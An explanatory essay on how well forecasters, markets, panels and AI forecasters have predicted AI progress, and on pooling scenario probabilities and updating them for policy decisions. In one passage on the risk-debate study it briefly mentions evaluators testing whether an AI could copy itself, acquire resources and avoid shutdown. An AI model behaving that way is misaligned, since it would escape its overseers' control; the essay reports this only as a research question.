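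| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
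| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The crowd was almost exactly right about benchmark progress twice, underestimated it twice and overestimated it once. Some of that accuracy came from lucky timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30 percent below the final result, while the median made afterward was around 10 percent above it.

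The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. For revenue, these ranges contained it only 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 87 percent for the benchmarks.

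The crowd made the opposite error about public opinion, expecting concern about technology to rise roughly fivefold when it rose by about half. Its forecasts about dangerous capabilities were mixed. OpenAI rates how much its models could help cause harm, and the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time.

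AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a crowd with a median date of 2030 for human-level machines was about right on benchmarks. Respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate on the five benchmarks, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The crowd's accuracy is therefore little reason to conclude that AI is on track for 2030, as the report notes a naive reader might, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores mean for 2030.

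### The LEAP panel and its three scenarios

FRI has repeatedly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent.

The panel, known as LEAP, also produced something close to a set of scenarios with probabilities. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at software engineering and independently solves major medical problems. According to the news site Aigazine, experts gave this scenario a 23 percent chance and the other two a combined 77 percent.

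Those numbers are forecasts of what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, so they aren't quite scenario weights. Asking for the best match ensures that every possible future is assigned to a scenario. But a panellist who is certain that a quarter of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" will answer 25 percent for "rapid", even though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another panellist might give the same answer because she thinks there is a 25 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid".

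The scenarios can't be scored until 2030, but some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look far too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent, which meant solving five problems because the test had only 15. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

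In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts with later events. He recalls predicting a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

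The panel was still making this error in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

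Panellists have raised their long-term forecasts slightly. FRI asked them twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later survey, experts gave an average probability of 35 percent to levels 9 and 10 combined, which roughly correspond to transformative AI in the usual sense.

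FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree that it existed before 2100 and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent. On the same condition, experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, or about 20 percent overall. That is well below the 35 percent chance they gave of AI having an impact on the scale of agriculture by 2040. Experts may expect AI to transform society before it meets FRI's definition, or they may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

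### A proof that researchers expected around 2054

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after the survey, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reported by Williams, followed in November 2026.

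A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early proof. If the chance was the same every year, a median 30 years away implies about 2.3 percent a year, or 4 percent by September 2026. Other groups named much earlier dates but gave 2026 a similarly low chance. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040, or about 6 percent a year. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 26.5 percent chance of a peer-reviewed solution before 2030, which works out at about 4 percent for the second half of 2026. Alexander reports that earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year.

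Todd's forecast was no better, at a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Six years before ChatGPT's success, Katja Grace surveyed researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited the survey and concluded that, overall, their forecasts had been "just right".

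### What is known about markets

The record of prediction markets on AI is harder to assess. Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket, for instance, has no AI category. Metaculus, where people forecast without trading, is easier to study. According to an analysis by Open Philanthropy, Metaculus's AI forecasts were better than chance but worse than its average for all subjects. The analysis also reports that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. It presents these conclusions as one person's views, which nobody else had thoroughly checked.

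Market prices do well on average across all subjects. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.077 for the prices of 3,175 resolved questions, mostly from Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. But roughly half of the market questions in that collection were priced within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, so they were almost settled already. A planner can therefore infer little from the low average score about an AI contract priced at 30 cents.

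A fair test of prediction markets would score the price of every resolved AI contract, including those where nothing happened, at fixed times such as a year, a month and a week before resolution. Checking only contracts on famous breakthroughs would be misleading. People remember those breakthroughs because they were surprising, so most of the earlier prices will look too low.

### When AI forecasters caught up

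Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare AI forecasters with people on a standard set of questions. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction platforms and half generated by software from public data such as share prices and economic statistics.

AI forecasters improved faster than some informed people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

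AI systems likely caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems had kept improving and answered newer questions, so FRI had to adjust for differences in difficulty. FRI acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

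A more important problem for planners is that participants could see, for each question, an earlier market price from a prediction platform. Dominus found that 442 of 527 human and AI entries did significantly worse than that price. None demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench ran its own basic AI models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. If an AI forecaster agrees with a market, it may have started from the market's price, so a planner shouldn't count the two as independent evidence.

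Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, in which current human professionals and AI systems answer the same questions. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots relative to a team of professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Period | Bots compared with professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
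| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Bots also entered the Metaculus Cup, an open contest on current events. One built by the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held half of the top ten. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

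An AI forecaster can match the best people on a general benchmark and still be badly wrong about AI, because a few bad misses barely change its average score. A 5 percent forecast that a Millennium problem will be solved scores 0.9025 if it is solved, but over 500 questions that miss raises the average by only 0.002. It would take nine or ten such misses to equal the whole gap between superforecasters and AI in October 2025.

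Two AI forecasters also gave odds of 1 percent and 2.2 percent to a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander, whose political allies are working for such a treaty, wrote that he didn't accept the numbers because the question was so unlike the ones these systems had been tested on. That is a reason to be uncertain about the numbers, but not to think they are too low. The forecasters' known misses were about what AI can do, and faster AI progress may not make governments act faster.

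### One surprise counted many times

If forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress, a planner could correct for this by raising the probability of every AI milestone. But if all the misses came from one surprise, forecasters may not repeat the error.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 10 percent chance each, and eight or more of them happen. If the milestones were independent and her probabilities were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2.7 million, so she was almost certainly wrong. Now suppose she believed that there was a 10 percent chance of a "fast" world, in which each milestone had an 82 percent chance, and a 90 percent chance of a "slow" world, in which each had a 2 percent chance. Every milestone still has a 10 percent chance overall:

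0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.10.

But the chance that at least eight happen is now about 7 percent. That result would be unlucky, but it wouldn't prove the forecasting was bad.

AI milestones are probably much closer to the second case. The same general improvement in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and helped AI win gold at the olympiad, so the four misses from the 2022 tournament may amount to little more than one independent miss. The misses on FrontierMath, Millennium problems and revenue also share causes, because better models solve more problems and attract more customers. Alexander reports that some forecasting experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

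Forecasts that underestimate progress can also be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that overestimate it. If the best score in May already exceeds the forecast for December, the forecast is clearly wrong in May, whereas one that was too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 looked too high when he wrote in October, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. Any review written before the deadlines will therefore overstate the share of wrong forecasts that were too slow.

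Some forecasters also make the opposite error and expect developments sooner than they happen. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own 12-month predictions, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Many of the wrong ones were too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. However, the report deliberately chooses bold predictions, so its record doesn't show what it would get wrong if it forecast everything.

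Even so, there are good reasons to think part of the error is a correctable bias. Forecasters kept missing after they had seen earlier misses. By April 2026, LEAP's panellists could have known about the results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and they still expected the time horizon to take eight months to reach a level that it almost reached in three weeks. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) graded ten predictions made in January by someone already known for taking rapid progress seriously. By August, AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, though planning a wedding was still well out of reach.

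Todd also identifies two mistakes behind his forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected low benchmark scores by adding points, although steady progress tends to multiply low scores. An AI that has gone from 2 to 4 percent should be expected to go from 10 to 20 percent in the same time, not from 10 to 12. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. The AI Digest crowd's results also suggest that people who take recent trends seriously can avoid most of the error on benchmarks.

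A moderate correction therefore seems best. For questions about what AI systems can do, a planner should start from the recent trend and forecast slower progress only if she has a reason to. She shouldn't forecast progress much faster than the trend, because the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress may come from only two or three separate surprises. She also shouldn't apply the correction to public opinion or treaties, where forecasters haven't consistently underestimated the pace of change.

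She should also link the milestones to one another. In the example with two worlds, seeing a single milestone happen raises the chance of the fast world from 10 to 82 percent. The chance of the next milestone then rises from 10 percent to

0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.02 = 68 percent.

She can represent this in an event graph by adding a node for fast AI progress, with arrows to all the milestones. Without that node or other links between the milestones, the probability of the next one would stay at 10 percent no matter how many of the others had already happened.

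## Combining the weights and using them in decisions

A planner may now have several probabilities for the same event and need a single number. The rule she uses to combine them can change the answer several-fold. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, provides an extreme case. The researchers brought together people sceptical about the danger from AI and people worried about it. By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20 percent.

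### Three pooling rules

The arithmetic mean of the two medians is (0.12 + 20)/2, or about 10 percent. It barely depends on the sceptics' median, and would still be about 10 percent if that median were a hundred times lower.

The geometric mean of odds gives low probabilities more influence. The planner converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the square root (because there are two forecasts), and converts the result back:

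√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, and 0.0173/1.0173 = 1.7 percent.

Extremising moves a pooled forecast further from 50 percent, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns 1.7 percent into 0.23 percent, and a power of 1.75 turns it into 0.08 percent, which is lower than either group's median.

A combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts can be right if the forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 percent, and each independently finds evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 percent. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine and the probability falls to 10 percent. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the starting point matters. If both forecasters had started at 10 percent and risen to 25, their combined evidence would give 50 percent.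 Nobody knows the right starting point for an existential catastrophe, so it is hard to say even whether to extremise up or down.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends extremising heavily when forecasters draw on very different information and very little when they work closely together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a different reason for extremising its AI system's forecasts: language models tend to be too cautious, and may give 60 percent when the right probability is 85 percent.

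Geometric means of odds may give a set of scenarios probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three scenarios will happen, and three experts each give 50 percent to a different one and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every scenario 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5. The planner can rescale the weights to 33.3 percent, but then a scenario's weight depends on whether she also asked about the others. Arithmetic means always add up to 100 percent if each expert's probabilities do.

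A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets seem well worth buying. Another commenter noted that the median and the geometric mean of odds had consistently beaten the arithmetic mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. That is good evidence for single questions, but it doesn't settle which rule is best for a set of scenarios.

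### Why the two camps disagreed

The choice between 10 and 1.7 percent depends partly on why the groups disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

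For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 possible "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of the questions could be answered by 2030.

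The debate changed few minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was unlikely to be the cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

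Long-term expectations mattered more. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in most economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halved population or very low well-being. The sceptics put it at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent.

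The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

These findings favour the arithmetic mean here. If the planner thinks one of the two worldviews is roughly right but can't tell which, her probability is the average of the two estimates, weighted by how much she trusts each view. An even split gives 10 percent, and a one-in-four chance that the worried group is right gives about 5 percent. Extremising has little justification, because the participants had spent two months sharing their evidence. However, the even split reflects only the researchers' decision to recruit 11 people for each side. The planner therefore has to choose her own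 weights, and she should report both medians next to the pooled number.

### Sources that copy one another

Pooling improves forecasts because separate errors partly cancel, but shared errors don't. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, averaging them helps only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or fewer than two.

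AI forecasters are especially likely to share errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports earlier findings that the forecasts of leading AI models can be highly correlated, so the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best group. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) says that a weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one that repeats the group's existing forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the possibility that human forecasters can also become less independent if many of them privately consult the same AI.

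The same thing happens with panels and scenarios. Panellists can look up market prices, and AI forecasters on ForecastBench could see them too. The Centre for Future Generations compared its projection for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, with the Metaculus median, and its outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. If its fastest scenario resembles *AI 2027*, the resemblance only weakly confirms either.

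A planner can reduce the double counting by pooling related sources first. Suppose a market gives 10 percent, three AI forecasters that read its price give 10, 11 and 12 percent, and an independent panel gives 30 percent. The average of all five is 14.6 percent. If she first averages the market and the AI forecasters, then averages the result with the panel's estimate, she gets 20.4 percent. This treats the four related sources as one, which gives them slightly too little weight if the AI forecasters added research of their own.

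### Whether to use weights at all

Planners in the Shell tradition would object to attaching probabilities to scenarios. If one scenario is labelled "60 percent", managers may plan only for that one, which leaves them with the single forecast that scenarios are meant to replace. The Centre for Future Generations left out likelihoods for a similar reason. It wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than ask which was most probable.

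The opposing argument is that planners who don't state probabilities still act on them. The centre itself discarded combinations it considered implausible, which amounts to giving them almost no weight. A ministry that spends most of its budget preparing for one future has also made a judgement about likelihood, but nobody can check it unless it is written down.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues take a position between these two. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as they would for an unlikely war, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would take years to prepare for.

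They sort policies by how much each depends on timing. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it won't. Officials should state which assumption a policy depends on. They should also base security measures on what AI systems can do in the laboratory, because acting only after a public release could be too late.

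Sarma and colleagues also describe the limits of preparing for the worst. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors and discourage useful research, and people can use a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending if nobody asks how small it is. A forecast also needs to show how a policy would change the outcome.

RAND's approach works well for cheap measures that help in every scenario. It is less helpful when two policies compete for the same money, because calling a scenario "plausible" doesn't settle how much to spend preparing for it. For those decisions, a planner needs at least a rough range of probabilities.

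### A decision with three scenarios

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The urgent programme would set up a powerful AI regulator within a year, at high cost and with many mistakes. The gradual one would train staff and write rules over ten years. The table shows invented scores for how well each would turn out, depending on when transformative AI arrives.

| | By the end of 2030 | 2031–2045 | Not by the end of 2045 |
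|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent programme | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Gradual programme | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Let f be the weight of the first scenario, and suppose the planner divides the rest equally between the other two. The expected scores are

urgent: 60f + 35(1 − f) = 35 + 25f
gradual: 50(1 − f) = 50 − 50f.

The two programmes are equally good when f is 20 percent. The urgent programme is better when f is higher, and the gradual one is better when f is lower. If the planner's probabilities for early arrival all fall on the same side of 20 percent, a more precise forecast won't change her choice.

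An official who accepts these scores and chooses the gradual programme is acting as if the chance of early arrival is below the 20 percent crossover, even if she refuses to name a number. The choice depends on the scores as much as on the weights. If the gradual programme scored 20 instead of 0 in the first scenario, the crossover would rise to 27 percent.

Now suppose the planner's best guess for f is 15 percent, but markets and panels suggest anything from 10 to 30.

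| Weight of early arrival | Urgent programme | Gradual programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| 15% | 38.8 | 42.5 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 42.5 | 35.0 |

If she chooses by expected value at her best guess, she will pick the gradual programme. She could instead decide that any expected score below 36 is unacceptable. She would then pick the urgent programme, because it stays above that level across the whole range, while the gradual one falls below it at 30 percent.

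The second rule protects her if she chose the wrong weight, but she gives up almost four points if her best guess is right. The rule's result also depends on the minimum she sets. With a minimum of 34, both programmes are acceptable and she can go back to expected value, but with a minimum of 38, neither is acceptable and she needs to design a third. A minimum is therefore most useful when it marks a real limit, such as a level of harm the government couldn't recover from, and least useful when she picks it after seeing the results.

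### Updating the weights

A signpost is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would make one scenario more likely. Suppose the planner picks one that Sarma and colleagues suggest, AI systems doing more than half of AI research, and estimates how likely an independent evaluator is to report it by the end of 2027 in each scenario. Bayes' rule then gives the new weights if it happens:

new weight = old weight × P(signpost, given the scenario) / P(signpost).

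| Transformative AI arrives | Old weight | Chance of signpost | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 15% | 60% | 9.0% | 46% |
| 2031–2045 | 42.5% | 20% | 8.5% | 43% |
| Not by the end of 2045 | 42.5% | 5% | 2.1% | 11% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.6% | 100% |

The products add up to the overall chance of the signpost, and dividing each product by that total gives the new weights. The urgent programme now has an expected score of 51, against 30 for the gradual one, so the planner should switch if she still can. If 2027 ends without the signpost, the weight on early arrival falls to about 7 percent.

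The planner should write down the middle column before the deadline. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can decide afterwards that the signpost never meant much. She must also avoid counting the same news twice. If a second evaluator merely repeats the first one's findings, applying the same update again would wrongly raise the weight of early arrival from 46 to 75 percent.

Even good signposts may not settle a dispute. To show how informative some of their better questions are, Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25 percent. An event with a 20 percent chance would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. That is a useful update, but the most informative questions for worried participants were mostly different from those for sceptics. The worried group's questions were about alignment,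 while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, which many planners track, were not a strong crux for either group.

Sarma and colleagues advise against making signposts trigger policies automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree about what a threshold means once an AI reaches it. The researchers instead suggest agreeing in advance that a signpost will reopen a decision. That seems sensible for expensive or irreversible policies, but a review is easy to postpone, so the agreement should at least set a date for it and name the person responsible.

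### Forecasts that change what they describe

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could similarly speed up that progress by attracting money and staff.

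A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI disaster has a 30 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads governments to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing 30 percent would reduce the chance to 15 percent, making the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 20 percent, the solution to p = 30 − 0.5p. If traders expect governments to react to a market's price, they should move the price towards 20 percent, even though the chance of disaster would be 30 percent if governments did not react.

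At least one senior policymaker appears to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, Kokotajlo. The story has also influenced work written for officials. The Centre for Future Generations used the story's projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own scenarios, and Sarma and colleagues cite the story and thank Kokotajlo for his feedback. None of this shows that the story changed a law, a budget or the pace of AI development.

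Still, readers' reactions to the story make its later predictions harder to score. If governments slow AI development because the story alarmed them, its prediction of superintelligence will fail partly for that reason. If companies or governments race harder because they believe it, the authors may get credit for predicting events they helped to cause. A grader can probably score the benchmark predictions for the months after publication in the usual way, since companies had already planned much of that work. For political events in 2027 and later, the grader should also ask whether the people involved had read the story and acted differently because of it.

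The newer forecasts avoid part of this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. But if someone does, those forecasts can't be scored, like a conditional market whose condition isn't met.
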